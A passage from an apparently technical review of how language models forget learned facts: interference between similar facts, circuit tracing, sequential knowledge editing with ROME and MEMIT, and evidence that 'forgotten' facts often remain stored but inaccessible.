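Here m is the margin, d is the number of dimensions in the representations, S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and each new fact's key, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting therefore increases with the learning rate, the number of new facts and their similarity to the old one. The rule leaves out any effect the new facts share, which would move many old facts in the same direction and add up instead of cancelling.

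### Invented towns and random identifiers

To test whether similarity matters, the same paper compares invented places that have town-like names, such as Bergadena, with invented places that have random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". It paired each place with a real country, and Qwen2.5-1.5B learned every pair. After the model learned a million places with town-like names, its accuracy on real places it had reliably known fell by 39 percentage points. After it learned a million with random identifiers, that accuracy fell by about four points. Replacing the real countries with invented ones barely changed either result, as the formula's emphasis on keys would suggest. Limited capacity is also a poor explanation, since the model had to store a million facts in both cases.

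Names between the two extremes gave intermediate results. The similarity in this table is the average cosine between the new names' representations and those of real cities, measured before fine-tuning:

| 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Town-like names, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
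| Town-like names, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Town-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The results rank as predicted, but the amounts of damage don't fit the rule above. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 have a sum of squared overlaps of at least 200,000, while the sum for 10,000 town-like names can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they did less than half as much. This may be because much of the 0.45 comes from features that all these representations share. Updates along these features also disturb the other new facts, so continued training would correct the updates. The paper says its theory predicts only the order of the results.

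Keys change during fine-tuning, although the derivation also assumes that they stay fixed. Training on town-like names shifted the model's representations of known places by about 11%, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. Training on random identifiers shifted them by about 5%, which the paper attributes to learning the question format.

### Old people lost before new ones are learned

Zucchet and colleagues studied interference in a model with 44 million weights, small enough to train from scratch. They invented 64,000 people, each with a name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. For each person, they used 20 wordings of each attribute for training and kept another five for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating sentences it had seen. The model trained for 16,000 updates on 128 biographies each, or about 32 biographies per person.

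They then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people only. Within the first few hundred updates, its knowledge of the original people collapsed, though it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The loss on the original people's attributes rose close to that of a model that predicts only from how common each attribute is, although the model still gave some correct answers. It eventually learned the new people's attributes, but this took much longer.

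Learning one fact disturbs others partly because the model was confidently wrong about people it had never seen. If it had spread its guesses evenly over the 200 universities in the data, an update would have lowered each wrong university's score by only 0.005η. If it gives a wrong university a probability of 0.9, the update lowers that university's score by 0.9η, and also lowers it for people with similar keys who did study there.

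The names make such overlaps likely. Zucchet and colleagues drew first and middle names from a list of 900 and last names from a list of 1,000. If the new people's names came from the same lists, each new person would have shared a name in the same position with roughly 200 of the original people. The original and new people would then resemble each other the way Milan and Bergadena do.

Zucchet and colleagues found that the model's attention to name tokens changed very little while it learned 4,000 new people. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the model kept its stored facts but stopped attending to the names it needed to look them up. They also reproduced the collapse in a network without attention. It had one hidden layer of 256 units and learned to match 8,192 random keys with 30 possible values before training on new pairs. The keys had only 64 dimensions, so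 two unrelated keys typically overlapped by about 1/√64, or 0.125, and even unrelated facts interfered with each other.

Given these results, the damage probably occurs in the feed-forward layers. The small network shows that such layers can produce the collapse, but not that they did so in the language model. The attention measurements are averages and don't capture changes in the information that attention passes on. Restoring the original feed-forward weights in the fine-tuned model would be a more direct test.

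Mixing biographies of the original people into fine-tuning, known as replay, reduced the final loss of knowledge and helped the model recover, but a sharp early drop remained. This may be because replay had not yet covered most of the original people. The first hundred updates contain 12,800 biographies, so even if every one described a different original person, four-fifths of the original people would not yet have appeared.

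Further training on people the model had already seen caused no such collapse. In another run, the model knew 8,000 frequently mentioned people well and correctly answered about half the questions on 120,000 rarer ones. Fine-tuning on the rarer people raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70%. The model's errors on people it partly knew were presumably smaller than on people it had never seen, and smaller errors produce smaller updates.

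### When the training population keeps changing

Zucchet and colleagues also divided the 64,000 people into groups and trained on one group after another. The model learned later groups faster, probably because its attention patterns had improved, but forgot each group much faster than it had learned it. These patterns varied more than in ordinary training but stayed fairly stable. In other runs, they alternated training between two groups, and returning to people the model had already seen did more good than harm.

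The learning rate started high and fell almost to zero, which changed the pattern. Late in training, knowledge of an earlier group sometimes dropped after a switch and then partly recovered, although training included nobody from that group again. With eight groups, the final model had more knowledge of the seventh than of the eighth. The learning rate was at about 15% of its maximum when the seventh group began and 4% when the eighth began. By then the updates were too small to teach the eighth group well or to erase knowledge of the seventh.

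Even at low learning rates, which keep each update small, the model eventually lost what it had known as it trained on many unfamiliar groups.

### Tracing the circuits that recall a fact

Mousavi and colleagues looked for interference inside a model by tracing its knowledge circuit, the set of connections that contribute most to recalling a type of fact. They treated the attention heads and feed-forward layers of LLaMA 1B as points in a network, with a connection, or edge, wherever one component's output feeds into another. For each of 16 countries, they gave the model the prompt "The name of the current head of state of … is", and then the same prompt with a different country. The importance of the edge from component u to component v is:

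importance = (z′_u − z_u) · (average of ∂L/∂z_v)

The first factor is the difference between u's outputs for the two prompts. The second measures how sensitive the model's preference for the right name is to v's input, averaged over 30 steps between the prompts. The circuit consists of the 50,000 edges with the largest importance in absolute value.

One epoch of training replaced most of the original circuit's edges, and the circuit's overlap with later circuits kept falling. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that training repeatedly rewrites the pathways for recalling facts, which would explain why models gain and lose facts during training.

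They also tested how well circuits work on their own by counting how often the correct name's first token was among the ten most probable. They took the edges of the circuits found before training, after epoch 7 and after epoch 10, and ran each set with the weights from every epoch. The epoch-7 circuit worked best at epoch 7 and then got worse, as the rewriting account predicts. But the circuit found before training worked best near the end. Its edges must still have carried information about the answers, because the circuit should have become less useful if training had simply replaced the old pathways.

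An edge can leave the list of 50,000 and still work. It may only have slipped from 49,000th place to 51,000th, just as an entity can drop from 60% recall to slightly below it. Jaccard similarity, the measure of overlap, also makes turnover look larger than it is. It divides the number of shared edges by the number of distinct edges across the two circuits, so two circuits that share half their edges score 33%. Tracing circuits under the original-model penalty, where recall hardly changed, would show how much turnover occurs without much learning.

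Another weakness is that all the prompts use one template, and most ask about facts that weren't new. Twelve of the 16 heads of state had been in office since 2022 or earlier, so the model could have known them from pre-training. Three others (Donald Trump, Karol Nawrocki and Catherine Connolly) were not in office on 2 January 2025, when Mousavi and colleagues downloaded the articles. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, is therefore the only recent office-holder whom the articles could have taught the model to name. The five repeated runs don't help, because they gave practically identical results for the same prompts.

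LLaMA 1B also didn't show the decline in recall that the circuits are supposed to explain. Its circuit changed most at the start of training, when its recall was rising. Mousavi and colleagues didn't trace the circuits of OLMo, whose recall did fall.

### Circuits that settle down

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, used the same method and found that circuits became more stable. They trained four small models, from 124 million to 1.3 billion weights, on 133,408 short biographies of 50,000 people. Most of the people were invented, and the rest were celebrities with invented attributes. As training continued, the circuits for recalling a person's city, subject of study or employer became steadily more like the final circuit. Recall within the circuits rose and then levelled off.

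The change came in two stages. At first the set of important edges changed quickly, and importance became concentrated in fewer of them. After a turning point, at epoch 7 in the smallest model and epoch 1 in the two largest, the edges changed more slowly and recall improved mainly because the same components worked better. Even the circuit found at the start improved in this second stage, like the one in LLaMA 1B. But circuits from after the turning point ended up performing 54% better on average than earlier ones, so the choice of edges still mattered.

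Falling overlap with the first circuit and rising overlap with the last are compatible, because a circuit that moves steadily from one arrangement to another shows both. Researchers need to compare each epoch with the next to find out whether training keeps rewriting a circuit or gradually settles on one, and neither paper reports that comparison. Ou and colleagues also average their recall curves over three epochs, which would smooth out brief losses, and they don't follow individual people.

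In a final experiment, they trained the smallest model on a second set of biographies, and more than 60% of the circuit's edges changed. Replaying some of the first set brought back parts of the old circuit. They interpret this as a sign that forgotten knowledge can be reactivated. But replay teaches the old facts again, so the model would need to use such edges even if none of the old knowledge had survived.

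### Cycles in a repeated collection

Interference explains cycles like the one in the Zorvathine example, where no document contradicted the fact. In a simple memory, though, repetition should make these cycles die out. Suppose two keys overlap by 0.7 and each update completely corrects its own fact. Correcting an error of 1 on the first fact creates an error of 0.7 on the second. Correcting that creates an error of 0.49 on the first, and the next correction creates an error of 0.34 on the second. After ten rounds, almost no error is left. Cao and colleagues saw losses shrink this way when they repeated 23 groups of facts.

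OLMo's cycles continued, perhaps because its errors hardly shrank. Its average loss fell by less than 4% between the second epoch and the tenth, so even familiar pages kept producing large updates, mostly for words that convey no fact. These updates could sustain the turnover, but they don't explain why OLMo lost more entities than it gained.

In this theory, the effect of the learning rate also depends on when a fact was learned. A lower rate protects facts from pre-training, because it shrinks the disturbances but not the margins those facts already have. A new fact's margin comes from the same training that disturbs it, so halving the rate roughly halves both. Chang and colleagues nevertheless found that new facts faded more slowly at lower rates. One reason could be that learning a fact creates errors on similar facts, and correcting those errors undoes the gain more slowly when updates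 are small.

The η² term in the general formula may matter too. If one step on a related fact adds 0.10 to a log-probability through the first term and subtracts 0.02 through the second, the log-probability rises by 0.08. With R unchanged, a step six times as large would add 0.60 and subtract 0.72, lowering the log-probability by 0.12.

The effects of data order are even harder to explain with this simple memory. Order matters because each update depends on the errors the model is making at the time, so the effects of the updates don't simply add up. In the two-key example, the model always recalls the fact trained last correctly. But that doesn't explain the early recovery that Yang and colleagues saw when they trained on articles in a fixed order. Their explanation depends on representations changing during training, and the keys in this memory are fixed.

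## What remains after twenty facts are taught in turn

O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, twenty invented facts in turn, without reteaching any it lost. After the last fact, they asked it about the previous nineteen. It answered 46% of the questions correctly when they had taught every fact with varied training examples, and 1% when they had taught every fact as one repeated sentence.

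### Five questions about Zorvathine

In repeated-sentence training, the model saw only the statement of the fact, in two near-identical framings, for up to 192 updates. In varied training, it saw 24 generated examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, worked consequences and contrasts with what one would normally expect. The test had five types of question, shown here for Zorvathine, the metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The scores are averages over 247 such facts just after the model learned each one, under strict marking, which requires the conclusion the question asks for:

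| Type | Example | Repeated sentence | Varied examples | Fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is Zorvathine's unusual property? | 97% | 88% | 99% |
| Paraphrase | What change of phase happens below −10 °C? | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Application | How would you liquefy a solid sample? | 52% | 73% | 91% |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen? | 40% | 60% | 83% |
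| Counterfactual | Does cooling the solid make it melt or freeze? | 23% | 50% | 75% |

Repeating the sentence taught the model to recite the fact, but varied examples were better at teaching it to use the fact. More repetition didn't help the model use the fact, as the counterfactual score stayed between 21% and 23% whether the model trained on the sentence for 24 updates or 192.

The varied examples include worked consequences, but O'Neill and colleagues found that these weren't needed. With 24 prompts that only asked for the fact in different ways, the gap between lenient and strict scores fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. Examples that spelled out consequences led to scores 8.7 points lower than these rewordings did.

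### Retention of the earlier facts

Before any later facts arrived, the model answered 65% of the questions about the repeated-sentence facts, so the 1% isn't a failure to learn. But the model had also lost much of its general ability. Its score on tests of mathematics, multiple choice and following a format fell from about 80% to between 3% and 37%. A gentler version, with 24 updates per fact, left that score at 54%, but the model still answered only 6% of questions about earlier facts. General damage therefore seems to be only part of the reason, although it was still substantial in the gentler version.

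Most of these facts contradict common knowledge, as Zorvathine does, which might make them unusually easy or hard to retain. A second set also included neutral facts, such as that a mineral is named after the basin where miners first found it. On this set, the model retained 2.9% after repeated sentences and 36.8% after varied examples, so the advantage of varied wording isn't limited to the first set. O'Neill and colleagues had predicted that facts contradicting common knowledge would fade faster, but retention was 12.3 points lower for the neutral facts. This agrees with what Sun and colleagues saw with clouds that graze like sheep. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from 19 matched comparisons and the two kinds of fact had different questions.

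Retention kept falling after twenty facts, but more slowly. With varied examples, it levelled off at 25–28% by the hundredth fact. In a separate run of a hundred facts, with learning rates tuned for each method, the model retained 9–12% of the facts taught with repeated sentences and 33–38% of those taught with varied examples. The 1% retention after only twenty facts therefore depends partly on the training settings, but varied examples led to better retention in both runs.

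Distillation, which trains the model to reproduce the predictions a teacher makes with the fact in its prompt, gave results in between. Retention after twenty facts was 14% when the teacher wrote the training text in advance. It was 27–32% when the model being trained wrote the text and the teacher supplied only the predictions to match, but by the end 35–46% of these models' outputs had fallen into loops.

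The loops came from the choice of teacher. In these runs, the teacher for each fact was the model as changed by all the previous facts, so errors could build up. In a later experiment, O'Neill and colleagues used the original model as the teacher for every fact. Retention rose from 21% to 54%, and the score on general tests rose by two points instead of falling by 31. This experiment used different questions and fewer updates, so its 54% isn't comparable with the 46% above. Even with the safest method they tried, the model lost nearly half of what it had been taught within twenty facts.

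### The wording of the later facts

The comparison of 1% with 46% changes two things at once. The facts under test had varied examples, and so did the facts that followed them. Varied examples might store a fact more firmly, or they might make later training less destructive. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues taught a single fact by one method and then ten others by the same method or the other one. They did this for 24 facts, in three runs each, which makes 288 sequences. Only questions that the model had answered correctly just after both ways of teaching the original fact counted. The share it could still answer at the end was:

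| | Ten later facts, repeated sentence | Ten later facts, varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact, repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact, varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts with varied examples instead of repeated sentences raised retention by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing how the model had learned the original fact had no clear effect (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1).

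This counts against the idea that good teaching can consolidate a fact. If it could, the fact taught with varied examples should have lasted longer. The model could initially answer more kinds of question about that fact, but on questions that both methods had taught successfully, the varied examples made it no less likely to forget the answers.

Each original fact here got its 192 updates in one burst, so repeated teaching over a longer period might consolidate a fact better. The choice of questions may also hide some benefit of varied examples, because it leaves out anything that only varied examples had taught. A question that both methods had taught may have had a similar margin under both.

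Another problem is that O'Neill and colleagues matched the number of updates but not how far the updates moved the weights. The model soon learns a single sentence almost perfectly, and further training on it should then produce tiny gradients. But Adam rescales gradients, so it can still move the weights a good deal. If repeated sentences moved the weights further, the size of the weight change would explain the effect, not the wording. Scaling every adapter to the same size before merging would help to test this.

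Training on repeated sentences also damaged more than recall of the original fact. Models that had learned the ten later facts this way did 45.5 points worse even with the original fact in their prompt. In a related test with questions that needed two facts, the model learned one unrelated fact from a repeated sentence and then answered every question with that sentence, scoring zero. One likely reason is that the easiest way to fit a single sentence is to make it probable after any prompt, and nothing in this training discourages that. Varied examples have many right answers, so the model has to use the question to fit them.

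### Keeping the updates apart

If facts disturb each other because their updates overlap, forcing the updates into separate directions should help. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning (2023)* introduced a way of doing this called O-LoRA, for teaching a model one task after another. In a LoRA adapter BA, the rows of A determine which directions in the input the adapter responds to. O-LoRA freezes the adapters for past tasks and adds a penalty to the loss when the rows of the new A overlap with the old ones:

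penalty = λ · Σ (new row · old row)²

The penalty is zero when every new row is at right angles to every old one. O'Neill and colleagues adapted the method to single facts, using one adapter per fact, but it made no detectable difference to how many earlier facts the model retained.

A possible reason is that the penalty doesn't stop the new adapter from responding to questions about old facts. The new adapter leaves an old fact alone if A_new · x = 0, where x is the internal representation of a question about that fact. The penalty only keeps the new adapter's rows at right angles to the old adapter's rows. At rank 16, the old adapter responds to just sixteen directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the new adapter can satisfy the penalty perfectly and still respond strongly to the rest of x.

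O'Neill and colleagues also tried using the old facts directly. Before each update, they computed the gradient of the loss on questions about the earlier facts and removed the part of the update that would raise this loss. Retention improved by 1.4 points over ordinary training. Removing a random part of the same size improved it by 1.8 points, so choosing the direction carefully did not help. The test covered only five stored facts, but the top of the confidence interval was 5 points, well below the intended gain of 15.

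The same calculation predicted the immediate effect of an update quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.795, but it did not predict forgetting by the end of the sequence, where the correlation was −0.258. The formula for how one step on a fact changes another therefore seems sound for a single step, but it poorly predicts the total change after fifteen more facts, by which time the weights and gradients have changed.

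### What was left of the facts that failed

O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in turn. When they used repeated sentences, they found 54 cases across three runs in which the model then failed every question about an earlier fact. When they used varied examples, they found only three. The model answered 46% of the questions about the facts taught with varied examples, so most of those facts must have been partly lost, with the model still able to answer some questions about them but not others.

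For the failed facts, they used the saved weights to calculate what share of the training sentence's gain in log-probability remained, much as Chang and colleagues did in pre-training. The median was 69% for repeated sentences and 79% for varied examples. Training on the other facts makes any sentence in this style more likely, even ones the model never saw, and correcting for this lowers the medians to 57% and 67%.

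Reporting how much of a gain in log-probability remains, as a percentage, can make a loss look small. Suppose teaching raises the log-probability of a 15-token sentence by 40, and 69% of that gain remains. The sentence is still about a trillion times more probable than before teaching, but about 240,000 times less probable than just after it. The measurement also covers only the training sentence, and the model could keep that sentence fairly likely while losing the link between it and a question.

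After training on repeated sentences, 68.8% of the wrong answers about these failed facts (225 of 327) contained a fact the model had learned later. When asked about Zorvathine, for example, the model might describe another invented substance. After training on varied examples, the figure was 1%, but it is based on only three failed facts.

It is unclear whether a forgotten fact is hidden or partly erased. Zhou found that models relearn a forgotten fact faster than they learn a new one, but a small test by O'Neill and colleagues complicates this. Retraining a forgotten fact took all the updates they allowed, while teaching a new one took eight. They suggest that retraining has to displace the newer answers first, but they tested too few facts to settle the question.

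As mentioned earlier, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% even with varied examples. The ability to use a new fact supplied in the prompt fell less, from 83% to 74%. The model may therefore have failed some questions because it had become weaker overall rather than because the fact was missing, so 46% is a rough figure for these settings.

### Sequential knowledge editing

Researchers in knowledge editing met the same problem earlier. Instead of training on text, many editing methods calculate a change to a feed-forward matrix, so that the key for a subject returns a new value. ROME does this in one layer, and MEMIT spreads the change over several. The calculation treats the layer as the kind of associative memory that explains interference:

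change in W = r · kᵀ · C⁻¹

Here k is the subject's key, and r is the difference between the value the matrix should return and the one it does. C is a matrix built from k and the keys of ordinary text. Its inverse shrinks the change in directions that are common in ordinary text.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made such edits one at a time to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights. With ROME, the models lost earlier edits slowly at first. Then, between the hundredth and thousandth edits, they lost nearly all of them at once, along with the ability to do other tasks. With MEMIT, they lost roughly a third as many facts and collapsed in a similar way after around 1,400 edits. A fine-tuned baseline never collapsed like this, but it kept only a handful of earlier edits at any time.

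The decline had two causes. The edited layer drifted steadily from its original weights until the other layers could no longer work with its output. In ROME, certain single edits also moved the layer about 400 times as far as a normal edit, and these disabled the model even when Gupta and colleagues made them first. ROME's sudden collapse was therefore mostly due to a flaw in the method rather than the accumulated effect of many small changes. MEMIT had no such edits, and its collapse did depend on the earlier edits.

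Later work on larger models found similar limits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) used MEMIT to edit Llama-3-8B in batches of 20 and found that accuracy on the first batch fell sharply as others followed. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the overall size of the edited matrices grew with every edit, to more than ten times the original under MEMIT and twice the original under AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing knowledge. AlphaEdit also fails over long sequences of edits, so failure doesn't require growth as large as MEMIT's.

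Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that both methods broke down after about 2,000 edits, whereas 10,000 edits calculated together in one batch still worked. They then derived a way to make edits one at a time that gives, in exact arithmetic, the same weights as the batch. The method adds the keys of all earlier edits to C and subtracts from r whatever those edits already contribute for the new key. So teaching facts in turn need not be worse than teaching them together, at least in a single matrix with fixed keys and values. Unlike O-LoRA, this method protects the keys that the old facts actually use, but it has to keep a running summary of them.

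In ordinary fine-tuning, the order of training can greatly affect how many facts a model retains. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of teaching the same 1,000 facts to LLaMA-3-8B. Training on each fact until the model had learned it, without returning to it later, gave 75.3% correct answers at the end. Going through all the facts in every epoch, still with a batch size of one, gave 99.7%. With a low-rank adapter, the figures were 3.8% and 90.5%. When they split the facts into five groups and taught the groups in turn, final accuracy was 51% on the first group and 96% on the last.

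Many studies had trained the fine-tuning baseline in the first way, which is probably why fine-tuning had a poor reputation as an editing method. The better method requires having all the facts at once, or saving them and training on them again whenever new ones arrive. Yang and colleagues argue that this is practical because the set of facts is small compared with a pre-training dataset.

The largest of these tests used real changes in the world. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built the WikiBigEdit benchmark from edits to the Wikidata database between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight time steps. On Llama-2-7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which stores its changes in separate copies of some weights, did not collapse, but within 10,000 edits accuracy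 had returned to the original model's level.

Plain LoRA training did better than the specialised editors. Thede and colleagues trained for ten epochs on each time step, so facts within a step were repeated and mixed, but the steps themselves were not. Accuracy held for roughly the first 100,000 pairs, then declined to its original level or below. Averaging each new adapter with the previous ones slowed learning at first but largely prevented the decline. A search system that put stored question-answer pairs in the prompt did better than every form of training, but took up to twice as long per question. Its accuracy on reworded questions about older facts also fell as similar entries accumulated in the store.

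Early edits can make later ones work better, so a long sequence does not always get steadily worse. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies editors that normalise each edit using statistics collected over all the edits so far. These editors did better on the second half of a sequence if they had also made the first half than if they started in the middle. But the comparison covers only how well the later edits succeed. An editor could get better at adding new facts while still losing the first ones it added.

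## Whether a forgotten fact is erased or only inaccessible

Mousavi and colleagues took the repeated falls in recall as evidence that later training had overwritten the facts. Their inference depends on the unstated premise that a model can recall any fact its weights still contain. The premise is false for human memory, since people often fail to recall a name and then remember it an hour later. Psychologists have distinguished stored from accessible memories since at least the 1960s. When a language model can no longer recall a fact that remains in its weights, the loss is called spurious forgetting.

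An erased fact has to be taught again, but a different prompt, some training on other facts or a small change to the weights may restore an inaccessible one. Whether a fact was erased or only inaccessible also affects how to interpret the acquisition-forgetting cycles, since a fact that the model regains in the sixth epoch may have been in the weights all along.

### Ways to look for a missing fact

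The easiest way to test whether a forgotten fact is still stored is to give the model a more helpful prompt. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving the model the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and having it finish the sentence or answer a question. They tested recall by asking about the fact without the article, for example which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by the first test, but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before they answered.

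Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of the two tests with the article, but as known only if the model passes all four questions without the article. Two of those four questions give the answer and ask for the subject. A model that passes each question 90% of the time, independently, would be scored as knowing only 66% of the facts.

More help also makes the model more likely to work out the answer instead of recalling it. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues left out facts that the context made easy to guess. A stronger safeguard is a control in which the same kind of help couldn't reveal a stored fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses such a control. It supplies only the first token of the answer and compares this with supplying wrong first tokens from the same type of answer that were equally likely beforehand.

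Another way to test whether a forgotten fact is still stored is to retrain the model briefly. Zhou retaught the forgotten fact itself. Retraining the model on other facts and checking whether the forgotten one returns is a stricter test, because this training never supplies the answer. Log-probabilities can be measured without retraining. O'Neill and colleagues used them to show that 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained for facts the model failed to recall, but they didn't show that the model could be made to answer questions about those facts again.

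Researchers can also edit the weights. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment by Holmov and colleagues (2026) on models edited with ROME and MEMIT. Masking under 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits that were not used to choose the mask. Because the mask was chosen without these edits, it could not have supplied the original facts, so the edited models must still have held most of them.

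### Losing the task but not the facts

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that a model infers from its prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. According to O'Neill and colleagues' summary of the results, lost behaviour returned when the prompts looked less like that data. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the Sun of the false-facts study) restored performance on earlier tasks by adding part of a worked answer, or even a meaningless suffix, to the prompt. A meaningless suffix can't supply missing knowledge, so the model must still have had the knowledge it needed. However, both studies concern whole tasks, and a model could keep the ability to do a task while losing particular facts.

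Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the idea on facts. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. They then fine-tuned it on questions about the same people, which taught it to answer questions without giving it new facts. Finally, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 invented people it had never seen.

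Within 150 updates of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues doubted that so few updates could erase so many facts. They took checkpoints from throughout training, trained each for one epoch on half of the questions about the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 updates and still 96% at the end of the last stage. The training questions covered different facts from the test questions, so they couldn't have restored the tested facts if the model had lost them.

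The weight changes are consistent with this. The first 150 updates on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space of directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that these updates mainly undid that training. Zheng and colleagues write performance as the sum of "task alignment" and underlying knowledge. A product would fit their results better, because the model scored only 10% with almost all of its knowledge intact.

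But the model had learned the original people's attributes over 80,000 updates of pre-training, and the question training had only taught it how to use them. The 96% is therefore good evidence that facts from pre-training can survive a collapse in recall. It is weaker evidence about facts first learned during fine-tuning, which usually appear far fewer times in training.

### Right answers in the wrong form

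A model can also fail a test while giving the right answer. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions. The model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. When they tested a subset of the same facts as both open and multiple-choice questions, the score on open questions fell by 19 points, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

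In a set of 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly after it, 77.3% of the errors were in the form or length of the answer. For example, the model might begin with the correct name and continue into an explanation. When the prompt included four examples, the model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly.

Much of this loss comes from exact-match scoring, which rejects a correct name if other words follow it. The more lenient word-recall score that Mousavi and colleagues used would have accepted many of these answers. But stable multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show that the facts were undamaged. A model's preference for the correct answer can weaken so much that it gives a different one to an open question, yet still picks the correct one over three wrong options. Chen and colleagues' results show that a fall in exact-match scores can greatly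 exaggerate how much a model has forgotten, but they don't rule out some real weakening.

### Old facts that return on their own

Zheng and colleagues needed more question training to bring the old facts back. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Vedant Palit and colleagues found a case in which old facts return while the model trains only on new ones, and they worked out a mechanism. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network that current language models use, and trained it on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers for each attribute into two lists, so that, for example, everyone in A works for an employer on the first list and everyone in B works for one on the second.

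They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people, without showing it A or B again. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's list, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 updates, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then declined slowly. In a version with feed-forward layers, recall of A fell only to 53%, recovered to 93%, and then declined to 75%.

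At the first model's low point, answers from B's list ranked above the correct answer for most facts about A. But when Palit and colleagues compared only the answers on A's list, the correct one still ranked first for 86% of the facts, whereas guessing would put it first only 1 or 2% of the time. The model had kept nearly all it knew about who in A had which attribute, but it was usually choosing answers from B's list.

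### How one shift can hide every old fact

Palit and colleagues reproduced all three phases in an associative memory with two layers. The key for fact i has a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

Here μ is the shared vector, e_i is a random vector for fact i, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the key is shared. In a language model, questions about employers have a shared part because they use the same wording for every person. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so any two keys overlap by about α.

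The first weight matrix, W₁, turns the key into a hidden state, h_i. The second, W₂, turns the hidden state into scores for the possible answers, and the softmax function turns those into probabilities:

h_i = W₁ k_i

p_i = softmax(W₂ · √d · h_i / ‖h_i‖)

‖h_i‖ is the length of the hidden state and d is its number of dimensions. Dividing by the length normalises the state, as Transformers also do. This gives every hidden state the same length, so if one part of the state grows, the other parts become smaller after the division.

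As in the Transformer, the old facts in A have answers in one half of the vocabulary, those in B have answers in the other half, and the new facts use B's half. Training on the new facts changes W₁, which moves the hidden state of every old fact a:

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) · Σ (k_b · k_a) · δ_b ≈ −α · δ̄

The sum adds up the interference between pairs of facts over all n new facts. δ_b is the gradient of new fact b's loss with respect to its hidden state, and δ̄ is the average of these gradients. Because every overlap is about α, the updates push all the old hidden states in the same direction, which Palit and colleagues call the common shift.

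The direction in which the old hidden states are pushed depends on what the errors on the new facts have in common. At first the model spreads its guesses over both halves of the vocabulary, although all the correct answers are in B's half. Correcting these errors raises the probability of different answers, but each correction shifts probability towards B's half. When the new answers come from both halves, the old hidden states still move together, but the push towards B's half is ten times weaker.

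The model quickly learns the part of the error that the new facts share. This shared part moves every hidden state with weight α, while a new fact's own error moves that fact's hidden state with weight 1/n. In the main simulation, α is 0.5 and n is 128, so the shared part has 64 times the weight. The old facts therefore collapse before the model has learned most of the new ones.

An invented example shows how normalisation helps to hide a fact. Suppose the individual part of an old fact's hidden state has length 1 and gives the correct answer a score of 6. The shift has length s and, before normalisation, adds 4s to the score of some answer in the other half. Dividing both scores by the total length, √(1 + s²), gives:

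| Length of the shift | Score of the correct answer | Score of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

The model gets the fact wrong when the shift reaches 2 and right again when it falls back to 1. The individual part, which identifies the correct answer, is the same in all three rows.

### Why the shift retracts

Nothing in the new data refers to A, so the shift must shrink because shrinking it helps with the new facts. To describe this, let s be the length of the shift, and assume that the new facts' hidden states extend equally far in the same direction. Palit and colleagues derive:

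ds/dt = α√d · σ · (σ·γ_sh − s·γ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

σ is the length of the individual part of a new fact's hidden state. The two γ terms are averages over the new facts. γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the correct answer over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the shift grows when the expression in the brackets is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

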